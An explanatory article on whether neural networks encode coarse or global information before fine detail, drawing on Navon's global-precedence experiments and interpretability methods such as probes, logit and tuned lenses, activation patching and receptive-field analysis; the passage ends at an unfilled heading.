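# Whether Global Summaries Precede Detailed Features in Neural Networks

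## What does it mean to say that the whole comes before the details?

Global precedence is the hypothesis, from the psychology of vision, that people take in the overall shape of a scene before its parts. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. A network processing a photograph of a beagle holds both coarse information (this is an animal) and fine information (this is a beagle), and either could come first. The order may also matter in practice for chatbots, because people ask them what is going on inside them. A chatbot might detect that something in its processing is unusual but identify it as "bread" only much later, or never. Its account of itself could then be right about the disturbance and wrong about the cause.

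"Global" and "first" can each mean several things, so two experiments can appear to disagree when they tested different meanings. Psychologists studying human vision had the same problem decades ago, and their debate helps separate the meanings. Some vocabulary about networks is useful before turning to that debate.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable values called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The list of numbers at one layer for one input is called an activation, and each entry is called a unit. Depth is how far along the series a computation happens, often given as a fraction, so layer 8 of a 16-layer network is at depth 0.5.

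A training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Engineers save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to discover the order in which a network learns things, usually by comparing checkpoints.

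Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running activation for each token. This running activation is the residual stream. Every layer makes two additions to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already present at a single token. In simplified form, the rule that Barez and colleagues give is

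h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is what attention adds there and M(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. The stream after layer 20 is thus the original numbers for the tokens plus everything that twenty layers have added. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory for this reason. The additive rule has a consequence for any question about order: a property that is readable at layer 20 may have arrived at layer 3 and simply stayed, so dating it means checking the layers in between.

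### Navon's letters

The dispute about wholes and parts is much older than neural networks. *Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm* (Kimchi, 1992) describes how structuralists such as Wilhelm Wundt held that the mind builds every percept from elementary sensations, while Gestalt psychologists held that the whole determines how each part appears. In the 1970s, David Navon proposed a testable version of the Gestalt position, in which perception runs from a rough overall structure to finer and finer analysis, so that "a scene is decomposed rather than built up".

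In earlier evidence for the idea, people shown a clock face with Greek letters for hours recognised the clock and missed the letters, but a clock is also easier to guess than an odd hour marker. *Forest Before Trees* (Navon, 1977) avoided this problem by using large letters made of small ones, such as a large H whose strokes are rows of small S's. Both levels draw on the same few characters, so they are about equally complex and familiar, and recognising one doesn't help people guess the other.

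In one experiment, people listened for the spoken name of a letter while such a figure flashed for 80 milliseconds. They responded more slowly when the large letter conflicted with the spoken name. The small letters made no measurable difference, and only three participants noticed that the figures contained letters. The small letters' size alone did not explain this, because the same letters interfered normally when they appeared by themselves.

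In another experiment, fourteen students saw each figure for 40 milliseconds and were asked to name either the large letter or the small letters and ignore the other. Naming the large letter took 462 to 477 milliseconds whatever the small ones were. Naming the small letters took 573 milliseconds when the large shape was a neutral rectangle and 581 when it matched, but 664 when it conflicted. Navon concluded that people can ignore the details but not the whole, and took this as support for global processing as a necessary earlier stage.

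Other psychologists soon found limits to this effect. Kinchla and Wolfe (1979), in *The order of visual processing*, varied the size of the figures and found that people spotted the large letter faster only when the display took up less than about 6 to 9 degrees of the visual field. With bigger displays, people spotted the small letters faster. The biggest display was still smaller than a sheet of typing paper at arm's length, but Navon's figures were at most 5.5 degrees. Kinchla and Wolfe had only three participants. A later study by Navon and Norman, which Kimchi describes, also found an advantage for the large shape at 17 degrees when all the small elements were on its outline, equally far from the centre of gaze. Even so, the effect depends on viewing conditions far more than the word "inevitable" in Navon's paper suggests.

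Kimchi raised a more basic objection, which also applies to networks. Kimchi uses "global advantage" for the finding that people respond faster to the large letter. Global precedence is one explanation of that finding, in which the visual system processes the large letter earlier. The speed-up could also arise at a later stage, such as when a person picks a response. Kimchi also noted that the little S's are not really parts of the big H, whose parts are two uprights and a crossbar. Replacing the S's with dots would not change the large letter. The figures therefore compare two levels of size, which is not quite the same as comparing a whole with its components.

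More recent work gives further reason to distinguish speed from order. *Global and Local Processing of Letters and Faces in Children and Adolescents* (Primativo, Daini and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the speed advantage and the one-way interference respond differently to the size, type and duration of the stimulus. This would be odd if both simply measured which level came first. In the paper's own experiments, typically developing children showed global precedence for letters but not for schematic faces.

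### Reverse hierarchy theory

Navon's results are hard to explain from the anatomy of the visual system. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to small features, such as a bar with a particular tilt at a particular place. Neurons in higher areas respond to shapes and kinds of object across much of the visual field, and get their input from the areas below. If the brain works upwards from bars to objects, it is not obvious why people notice the object first.

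In *View from the top* (2002), Shaul Hochstein and Merav Ahissar propose reverse hierarchy theory, in which processing runs up the visual hierarchy automatically and unconsciously. Conscious perception begins at the top, with the gist of the scene, and moves down only when a task calls for detail. They call the first stage of perception "vision at a glance" and the later one "vision with scrutiny". They attribute the way an odd item seems to jump out of a display to high areas, which respond to large parts of the visual field, whereas fine discriminations require a return to low areas. Hochstein and Ahissar thus agree with Navon that people notice the whole first, but disagree with him about what the brain computes first.

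Tjøstheim and Balkenius (2018), in *Cumulative inhibition in neural networks*, describe a test by Campana and colleagues, who replaced Navon's letters with textures of short oriented lines. People reported the overall orientation faster than that of the individual lines, as the theory predicts, though the gap was only about 0.05 seconds. There is also evidence against the theory's claim that the brain builds global features up from local ones. *Rapid Processing of a Global Feature in the ON Visual Pathways* reports that monkeys detected whether a shape had a hole in it, a property of the whole shape, faster than they detected differences in line segments or a change in colour. The researchers suggest that the brain may process some global features alongside local ones rather than after them. Kimchi's warning also applies to these experiments, since they measured detection speed.

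The theory also covers learning. Ahissar and Hochstein (2004), in *The reverse hierarchy theory of visual perceptual learning*, had people practise finding one bar tilted differently from many identical ones, with a masking pattern shown soon after. People improved first on the easy trials, where the mask came later, and that skill transferred to bars at new angles. Improvement on the hard trials came later and held only for the angles and positions they had practised. They inferred that learning starts in high-level brain areas, which generalise, and moves down to low-level ones, which do not. They concede that inferring a location in the brain from behaviour rests on assumptions that nobody has fully confirmed.

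### Four meanings of "global", three of "first"

"Global" in this literature can mean spatially global, depending on a large part of the input, as the outline of Navon's big H does. It can also mean a coarse category, such as "animal" as opposed to "beagle". Something can be global in one sense but not the other. Telling a greyhound from a dachshund is a fine distinction, but it takes the proportions of the whole body. Conversely, a small patch of feathers may be enough to identify the coarse category "bird".

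A third use of the word refers to simple statistics of the data, meaning averages and counts that ignore how things are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph at random destroys the outline and the animal but leaves the average brightness unchanged. In text, the simplest statistic is how common each word is. A model that had learned only this would often predict "the", whatever came before it, and would have learned nothing about any sentence as a whole.

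The last sense is an unspecific signal, which indicates that something is present or unusual but not what it is. A smoke alarm, for example, sounds for both burnt toast and a house fire, and its noise is not a summary of the fire. Logically, such a signal is a very coarse category, because "something is unusual" follows from "the word bread is unusual" just as "animal" follows from "beagle". But a network need not compute the signal from the details.

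Suppose that μ is the usual activation at some layer, a is the actual one, and the alarm measures the squared distance between them, ‖a − μ‖². If a = μ + v, where v is a vector that stands for some concept, the squared distance is ‖v‖², which depends on the length of v but not its direction, so vectors of equal length for "bread" and "volcano" set off the same alarm. Working out that the concept is a kind of food requires the direction. An early alarm would therefore be no evidence that a network forms summaries early, since the network may not have summarised anything.

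"First" can mean at an earlier layer, earlier in training, or earlier in what a person or model reports. Reverse hierarchy theory implies that the brain processes local features first, but that people become aware of the gist first and learn general skills first. The order of processing can also depend on the task. The brain recordings in *Evidence that neural information flow is reversed* suggest that information flows one way when people look at an object and the other way when they reconstruct it from memory.

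The order in which a language model reports things need not match the order in which its layers compute them. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the layers, so even the first word of a report normally comes after the last layer has finished processing the question. If a model writes "something seems odd" and only then "it may be about bread", we can't tell from that order alone which layer computed each one.

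| Word | Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Spatially global | Depends on a large part of the input | The outline of a large H |
| Global | Coarse category | A broad level of a category hierarchy | "Animal", not "beagle" |
| Global | Simple statistic | An average or count that ignores arrangement | Average brightness; how common a word is |
| Global | Unspecific signal | Something is there or unusual, with no indication of what | A smoke alarm |
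| First | In depth | At an earlier layer | Strokes at layer 1, letter shapes at layer 5 |
| First | In training | At an earlier checkpoint | A skill present after 1,000 steps, another only after 50,000 |
| First | In report | Stated sooner, or stated when the other is not | "Something is odd", with or without "it is bread" |

### A large H in a convolutional network

In Navon's figure, the order by depth is the opposite of the order by report. A convolutional network is an image network in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer. The pixels that can affect a unit make up its receptive field. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that stacking layers widens this field. For example, a unit that covers a 2×2 patch of units, each covering an overlapping 2×2 patch of pixels, depends on nine pixels in all.

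*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the receptive fields for VGG16, a network with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three layers whose units connect to everything in the layer before. VGG16 takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A large H in that picture, made of small S's and measuring seven S's tall and five wide, would be 176 pixels tall and 124 wide if each S were 20 pixels square and the gaps were 6 pixels.

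| Convolutional layer | Receptive field (pixels across) | What fits inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A piece of the edge of one stroke |
| 4 | 14 | Part of the curve of one S |
| 5 | 24 | One whole S |
| 8 | 60 | Two neighbouring S's |
| 11 | 132 | The width of the H |
| 13 | 196 | The whole H |

No unit before layer 8 can respond to the arrangement of even two complete S's, and no unit before layer 13 receives input from the whole H. The network's wiring therefore puts the strokes first in depth, and training cannot change that. In contrast, when the two levels conflicted, as they do here, people in Navon's experiment identified the large letter almost two tenths of a second sooner than the small ones.

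The argument gives only the earliest layer where the H could emerge. A unit's receptive field includes everything that could affect the unit, but much of it may have little influence. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) measured this influence by covering one small square of an image at a time and recording how much each unit's value changed. The regions that mattered were much smaller than the theoretical receptive fields, especially in later layers. The H may therefore emerge later than the table suggests, perhaps only in the last three layers.

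The limit also doesn't determine which letter the network can identify first. A unit at layer 5 can have a whole S in its receptive field without distinguishing it from other curves. Yu and colleagues found that layer 8 of VGG16 grouped image patches by texture and simple shape, such as slanted lines or fur, while layer 13 grouped them by content, such as cars or dog faces. The identities of the small S and the large H could both emerge late, in either order, so finding the order requires testing trained networks on such figures.

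Transformers lack even the guarantee about strokes, because attention has no small window. In a language model, it can draw on every earlier token from the first layer onwards (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). At the first layer, the representations of those tokens contain little more than each token's identity and position, so a general reading of the text still takes some computation. But the architecture does not force a transformer to work out the details before the gist.

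## How can the order be measured?

A network's wiring rarely determines which of two labels becomes available first, so researchers record a trained network's activations and test what they can read from each layer. They mainly use probes, which need labelled examples, and lenses, which need none and are mostly used on language models. A separate method, activation patching, tests whether the network uses the information.

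### Linear probes

A probe takes the activation at one layer and predicts a label from it, such as the breed of the dog in a photograph. Barez and colleagues give the standard linear form as

ŷ = g(W h(ℓ) + b)

where h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits to labelled examples, and g turns the resulting scores into a probability for each label. The network itself stays as it was.

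To compare coarse and fine information, a researcher runs several thousand labelled photographs through the network and saves the activations at every layer. At each layer, the researcher fits one probe for the coarse label and one for the fine label, and tests both on held-out photographs. The onset layer for a label is the first layer at which its probe passes a threshold fixed in advance. Some studies use no labels and instead look for natural groups among the activations, for example with density-peak clustering.

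The same procedure can show when information appears during training. The researcher keeps the layer fixed and fits a new probe at each checkpoint, because further training may change how the network stores a property. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, did this with OLMo 3, a language model with public training checkpoints. They disturbed the model's activations while it read one of nine numbered sentences, then fitted a probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. After 8.4 billion tokens of training text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, the two figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. A probe can therefore detect information much earlier in training than the model's answers begin to reflect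 it.

### Why the fine label includes the coarse one

If a probe can read "animal" at layer 5 but "beagle" only at layer 10, layer 5 must still hold at least as much information about the fine label as about the coarse one.

Let F be the fine label and C the coarse one. The mutual information I(h;F) is the number of bits by which seeing the activation h reduces uncertainty about F, where one bit halves a set of equally likely options. Every fine class belongs to exactly one group, so anyone who knows F also knows C, and information about F is the same as information about the pair. The chain rule of information theory splits the pair into two parts:

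I(h;F) = I(h;F,C) = I(h;C) + I(h;F|C)

The last term is the detail that h adds once the group is known. It can't be negative, so I(h;F) is at least as large as I(h;C) at every layer of every network. For example, an activation that identifies an input as an animal also gives some information about its breed, because it rules out every truck.

A sensible test of "coarse first" should compare the information a layer's activations h carry about the coarse label, I(h;C), with the information they add about the fine label once the coarse label is known, I(h;F|C). Each quantity has its own maximum. With 100 equally common classes in 20 groups of five, identifying the class takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, made up of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits for the group and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for the class within the group. The coarse label comes first in depth if I(h;C) gets close to 4.32 bits in earlier layers than I(h;F|C)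 gets close to 2.32 bits.

Raw accuracy can hide this. Suppose a fine probe is right 45% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 99 classes. Four of those 99 belong to the right group, so the probe also names the right group in some of the cases where it gets the class wrong:

45% + 55% × 4/99 = 47.2%

A separate coarse probe that scores 47% therefore shows no coarse information beyond what the fine probe captured, because that would require accuracy above 47.2%.

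The table compares two invented layers with the same fine accuracy. At layer A, the activation determines the exact class for 44.4% of images and carries no information about the rest, so the probe has to guess. At layer B, it determines the exact class for 36.3% of images and only the group for another 42.7%.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine accuracy | 45% | 45% |
| Coarse accuracy | 47.2% | 80% |
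| Coarse information, out of 4.32 bits | 1.92 (44%) | 3.41 (79%) |
| Remaining detail, out of 2.32 bits | 1.03 (44%) | 0.84 (36%) |

Coarse accuracy is higher than fine accuracy at both layers, but coarse information is further along only at layer B. At layer A, coarse and fine information are equally far along.

### Information that a probe can use

Taken literally, mutual information can't show the coarse label arriving at a later layer than the first. The data-processing inequality states that computing on data never adds information about anything else. Each layer computes its activation from the one before, so information about the coarse label or the breed can only stay level or fall with depth. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded that the activations of BERT, an early transformer, contain exactly as much information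 about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, as long as no two sentences produce identical activations.

What does change with depth is how easily a simple program can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the mathematical sense, yet makes its contents far easier to predict. They define usable information as

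I_V(h→F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F|h)

where V is a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(F|h) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach when it sees h, and H_V(F) is the lowest it can reach without h. This quantity can rise from one layer to the next. An order in depth is therefore always relative to a family of probes. "Coarse first" for linear probes means that the network has made the group easy to extract linearly at an earlier layer than the remaining detail.

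The neat split into two parts can fail if the researcher fits separate coarse and fine probes, because one may suit its task better than the other. A group's five classes might lie scattered among the activations, for example, so that a linear probe could name each class but not separate the group as a whole. One remedy is to use a single fine probe for both. If q(F) is the probability that it gives to the correct class, and q(C) is the sum of its probabilities for the five classes in the correct group, then for every image

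−log q(F) = −log q(C) − log q(F|C)

The probe's average error splits exactly, and subtracting the two parts from 4.32 and 2.32 bits gives estimates that the researcher can compare with each other. As Pimentel and colleagues show, estimates of this type are lower bounds on the true information, because a poor probe can only make the activation look less informative than it is. (On a small test set, chance can still push an estimate too high.)

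Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer another way to isolate the detail. They fit one probe on baseline information alone and another on the baseline plus the activation, then compare their performance. With the coarse label as the baseline, the difference estimates how much the activation adds beyond that label. Their own baseline was the identity of the word. Ordinary probing of RoBERTa, a twelve-layer language model, suggested that information about a word's part of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper. The older model ELMo showed a similar pattern. Between its two context-sensitive layers, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits on the ordinary measure, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 on the conditional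 one.

### Fair comparisons between coarse and fine

Different chance levels can distort the comparison between coarse and fine labels. Guessing gives 5% accuracy with 20 groups and 1% with 100 classes, so a coarse probe can reach a 5% threshold without any information. A common correction rescales accuracy a using the chance level c, as (a − c)/(1 − c). For layer A in the table, the corrected accuracy is 0.444 for both labels, so neither is ahead.

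Correcting for chance does not remove differences in difficulty between coarse and fine labels. Beagles and basset hounds look more alike than dogs and trucks do, even in the raw pixels, and a coarse probe sees five times as many examples of each label as a fine probe fitted to the same photographs. One control is to sort the 100 classes into 20 random groups of five and probe for those as well. The random groups have the same chance level and number of examples as the real groups, so if the real groups become readable no earlier, there is no evidence from this test that the network favours the real hierarchy.

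In text, a word's identity may be enough to determine its coarse label. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with a control that used only each word's identity. The activations gave a higher estimate of information about part of speech in just five of eleven languages, since most words are not very ambiguous. A probe that identifies nouns at the first layer may therefore be using information that was already in the input rather than anything the network computed.

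Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can change which information appears to come first. Suppose the coarse information reaches half its ceiling at layer 3 and 90% of it at layer 11, while the remaining detail reaches the same marks at layers 6 and 9. The coarse information then comes first at a 50% threshold but second at a 90% threshold. The same risk applies to choosing the layer or strength of an intervention. Rubin and colleagues report that they picked their main setting after looking at a wider sweep, and that the gap between the probe and the model's answers depends heavily on the setting.

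Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. In work that Pimentel and colleagues discuss, Hewitt and Liang asked whether a highly accurate probe shows that the activations encode a property, or whether the probe has "just learned the task". To check, they use a control task, in which the probe learns arbitrary labels for words. A probe that does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones may be succeeding by memorising. Pimentel and colleagues call the question a false dichotomy. They argue that if the aim is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe is always best, because it gives the tightest bound.

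That argument works for whether information is present, but not for the order in which it appears. A sufficiently powerful probe could in principle extract everything from the first layer, so no label would come before any other. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for a different reason, citing a result that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to carry out a chosen computation. For claims about depth, the safest practice is probably to try several families of probe and check whether the order stays the same.

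A network with random weights is another baseline. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the probe identified the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time before any training, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. The architecture alone can carry some signals forward, so a researcher can credit training only with the improvement over the untrained network.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

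A language model offers a way to read its activations without labels. At the end of its computation, it multiplies the last activation by a matrix, W_U, that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and it converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the last activation is h(ℓ) plus everything that the layers after ℓ add. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves those later additions out:

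LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = W_U · norm(h(ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The result is a prediction of the next token as if the model had stopped at layer ℓ. Comparing these predictions across layers shows at which layer the model's final answer becomes the most likely token.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to earlier layers, often fails. It leaves out what the later layers add, which may not average to zero, and the model may rely on that average as a constant. The way activations encode information also changes from layer to layer, so the final step may decode early layers incorrectly. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just returned the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B,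 its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(T(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

The matrix T(ℓ) converts the activation into the form that the last step uses, and the vector b(ℓ), called the bias, stands in for the average of what later layers add. Belrose and colleagues fit both to match the model's final prediction rather than the word that came next, so the fitting does not push the lens to learn facts about language that the model lacks. They also checked whether the lens depends on the same features as the model. When they erased directions in the activations of one Pythia model, those that mattered most to the lens tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation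 of 0.89 at layer 18.

The choice of lens affects the onset layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top prediction was correct at each layer of a twelve-layer model, over about 205,000 tokens.

| Accuracy threshold | First layer, tuned lens | First layer, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 6 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 |

The figures come from *Darkness Visible* (2026), which numbers the layers from 0 to 11. The lenses' results differ most in the early layers, which matter most for claims about what comes first, and are identical by the last layer.

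Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to compare the order in which answers settle across layers with the order in which they are learned in training. For each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks, they recorded the layer after which a Pythia model's top answer stopped changing. They then used 143 checkpoints of the same model to find when in training its answer became fixed. With the tuned lens, answers that took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers on all eleven tasks they report, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the tuned lens gave a correlation of 0.59, while the older logit lens gave −0.34, which would suggest that late-learned answers settle earlier.

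### Common words or rare words in the early layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a sharper disagreement between the tuned lens and the logit lens. They divided the vocabularies of four language models into bands by how common each token is in English Wikipedia. They then gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top guess at each layer. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the top guesses in the early layers. The tuned lens result suggests that a simple statistic, word frequency, comes before any detail, but the logit lens result does not.

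They argue for the tuned lens because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens, so a lens that decodes an activation badly will usually predict one of them. To test whether the tuned lens artificially favours common words, they also averaged the probability each lens gave to each token over many passages. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the final layer, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers.

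For the second test, they trained a new tuned lens in which the word "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. If the training procedure alone had caused the common-word guesses, "the" should have become a rare guess, but it was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. They add that the same training procedure applies at every layer, yet common words dominate the top guesses only in the early ones.

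The first test is weaker than it looks, because a tuned lens that ignored the activation and always gave the model's average prediction would pass it perfectly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model's layers, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost entirely because of its bias, b(ℓ), which is the same for every input. If the same were true of Pythia, the common words could come from b(ℓ), and so from the average effect of later layers, while the early activations might contain no guess at all.

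The argument from layers doesn't rule this out either, because later activations contain more information about the next word, so the lens would rely less on averages there. The test with "the" is better evidence, though it covers only one word. It would be more direct to give the tuned lens activations from unrelated passages. If it produced the same common words, the early activations would not be their source. For now, the tuned lens better predicts the model's final output, but the common words are uncertain evidence about what the early layers represent.

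A lens that predicts the next word may also miss coarse categories. The Claude study tested whether lenses could recover concepts that a model uses on the way to an answer but doesn't output. The tuned lens did worst, and on two of the six kinds of prompt it recovered almost nothing. A coarse category may be such a concept, since a model completing a sentence about a beagle might use the category "animal" without ever being about to write the word.

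### Activation patching

Probes and lenses show what someone could extract from an activation, but the network may never use that information. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activation at a chosen layer and token, then runs it on a second input with the saved activation substituted at the same place. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the patched activation carries information that the later layers use.

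Gupta and colleagues tested the tuned lens with patching, which doesn't rely on any lens. They took activations from a model judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and inserted them while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a later one. The layer where the answers switched matched the tuned lens's prediction in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the lens put the switch too late, partly because it ranked "neutral" highly, which was not an option. These results support the tuned lens in the middle layers, but they don't settle the dispute about common words in the first layers.

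To test whether a network uses a coarse label, a researcher can copy only the component of an activation that lies in the directions a probe uses, as Barez and colleagues describe. In an image network, one could copy the "vehicle" component from a run on a photograph of a truck into a run on a photograph of a beagle. If the network then outputs a vehicle label, its later layers use that component. Repeating this at each layer, for both the coarse label and the detail within it, would show where each begins to affect the answer.

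A related method, amnesic probing, removes information instead of replacing it. If w is the direction that a probe uses for some property, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers can remove information about a property from a network and then measure how much its performance drops. A drop suggests that the network used the property, but Barez and colleagues warn that the removal may be incomplete or may damage other information. The lack of a drop is weak evidence that the network didn't use the property, because it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

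Amnesic probing has a particular problem with coarse and fine labels, because naming the exact class means naming its group as well. If a researcher could remove all information about the group from an activation, nobody could name the class from it more than 5% of the time in the example of 100 classes. Accuracy on breeds would collapse even in a network that computes the breed and the group separately, so the collapse would not show that the network works out "animal" first and uses it to reach "beagle".

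## Do image networks represent the whole before the parts?

In image networks, the answer depends on whether "global" refers to space or to categories. Convolutional networks respond to small patches before large shapes, and several well-known ones barely use large shapes to recognise objects. But convolutional networks also separate animals from man-made objects many layers before they separate one kind of animal from another. Vision transformers can combine distant parts of a picture from the first layer, so their order from small patches to large shapes is less fixed.

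### How receptive fields grow

Each layer of a convolutional network widens the receptive field by an amount that depends on how far apart its input units are. For the 3×3 windows in VGG16, the rule is

r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + 2j

where r(ℓ) is the receptive field after layer ℓ and j is the spacing, in pixels, between neighbouring units in the layer below. VGG16 also has pooling steps, which merge each 2×2 group of units into one and so double j. A convolutional layer in the first block therefore adds 2 pixels, while one in the last block adds 32. Growth is slow at first and fast at the end, which is why only the last of the thirteen convolutional layers could take in the whole of the large H described earlier.

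A unit in the first few layers can respond only to something a few pixels wide, such as an edge or a patch of texture. Researchers who looked inside trained networks found the expected sequence, which Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* as colours, edges and textures first, then parts and objects.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how much of the receptive field matters in practice. They calculated how strongly the value of a unit at the centre of a layer responds to a tiny change in each pixel of the picture. The pixels with a strong influence make up the unit's effective receptive field. In ResNets, which are convolutional networks whose layers add to a running total much as a transformer's do, this field stayed small and grew gradually with depth.

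### Global mixing in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches gives 196 of them, and an additional class token gathers information for the final label. Attention can connect any two patches, so information can cross the whole image in a single layer.

To find out whether trained networks use this freedom, researchers measure attention distance. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has weights a(i,j), which add up to 1 for each patch i and set how much patch i draws from patch j. The attention distance for patch i is

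D(i) = Σⱼ a(i,j) d(i,j)

where d(i,j) is the distance between the two patches in pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others stay local. Raghu and colleagues found the same mixture when they averaged over 5,000 examples, and found that in the highest layers every head was global.

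"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" tests whether access to the whole image leads to different features. It compares the activations of groups of first-layer attention heads, from the most local to the most global, with those in the early layers of a ResNet. The most local heads were the most similar, and similarity fell steadily as average attention distance rose. The transformer's global heads therefore compute features that the early layers of a convolutional network do not.

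Local processing still seems to be useful early on, even though the architecture lets the network start with the whole picture. The largest transformers developed some local heads in their first layers when trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. When trained only on the smaller ImageNet collection, they developed none and performed much worse.

An early activation can also have access to the whole picture without describing all of it. Raghu and colleagues found that the effective receptive fields of vision transformers were larger than those of ResNets in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through the network. Even so, each patch's activation depended heavily on the patch itself, because the residual stream carries the original patch forward. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) reports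 that the fields of several vision transformers also mainly highlight the patch in question and draw only partly on the others.

### Navon figures as a test for networks

Receptive fields set limits on what a network can represent, but they don't show which level of a Navon figure has more effect on it. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned Navon's finding about people into a measurement that works on any layer. They recorded how far apart a layer's activations were for pairs of Navon figures. If G is the average gap when only the large shape changes, and L is the average gap when only the small shapes change, their index is

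(G − L) / (G + L)

A positive value indicates a global advantage. People have this advantage, since they find a figure faster when its large shape differs than when its small shapes differ.

A VGG-16 network with random weights showed a clear global advantage. After training on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, it showed a slight global advantage in its first layers but a strong local advantage in later ones. None of the five trained networks tested (VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) showed the human global advantage at the final layer.

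The early global advantage probably does not show that the network recognises the large shape first, because units in those layers cover only a few pixels. Rearranging the small elements changes which parts of the picture are blank, whereas replacing small circles with small squares leaves most of the dark pixels roughly where they were. That difference alone could explain why changing the large shape alters activations more. The later shift towards the local level is more informative because units in those layers cover large areas and could in principle respond to the large shape. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the shift comes from the need to tell very similar classes apart, such as ImageNet's roughly 90 kinds of dog, but they did not test this.

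Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou (2023), in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined networks' answers instead of their activations. They trained networks further on 3,000 plain pictures of circles and squares, then showed them 4,152 Navon figures, in which small circles or squares formed a larger circle or square. They scored the answers against the small shapes and against the large one. They also added a Global Advantage Stream, which filters out fine detail before the network processes the picture.

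| Network | Accuracy on the small shapes | Accuracy on the large shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 54% |
| InceptionV3 | 76% | 62% |
| Global Advantage Stream | 56% | 86% |

A network that ignored the large shape completely would score about 50%, the same as guessing, because the two levels agree by chance in about half of the figures. If they agree in exactly half, the scores imply that ResNet-18 gave the small shape for about 82% of the figures where the levels conflicted, a strong preference for detail, and InceptionV3 for about 63%, a moderate one. The pictures of plain shapes did not indicate which level to answer about, so the result shows only a preference, and the large shape could still be readable somewhere inside either network.

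### Scrambled and jagged silhouettes

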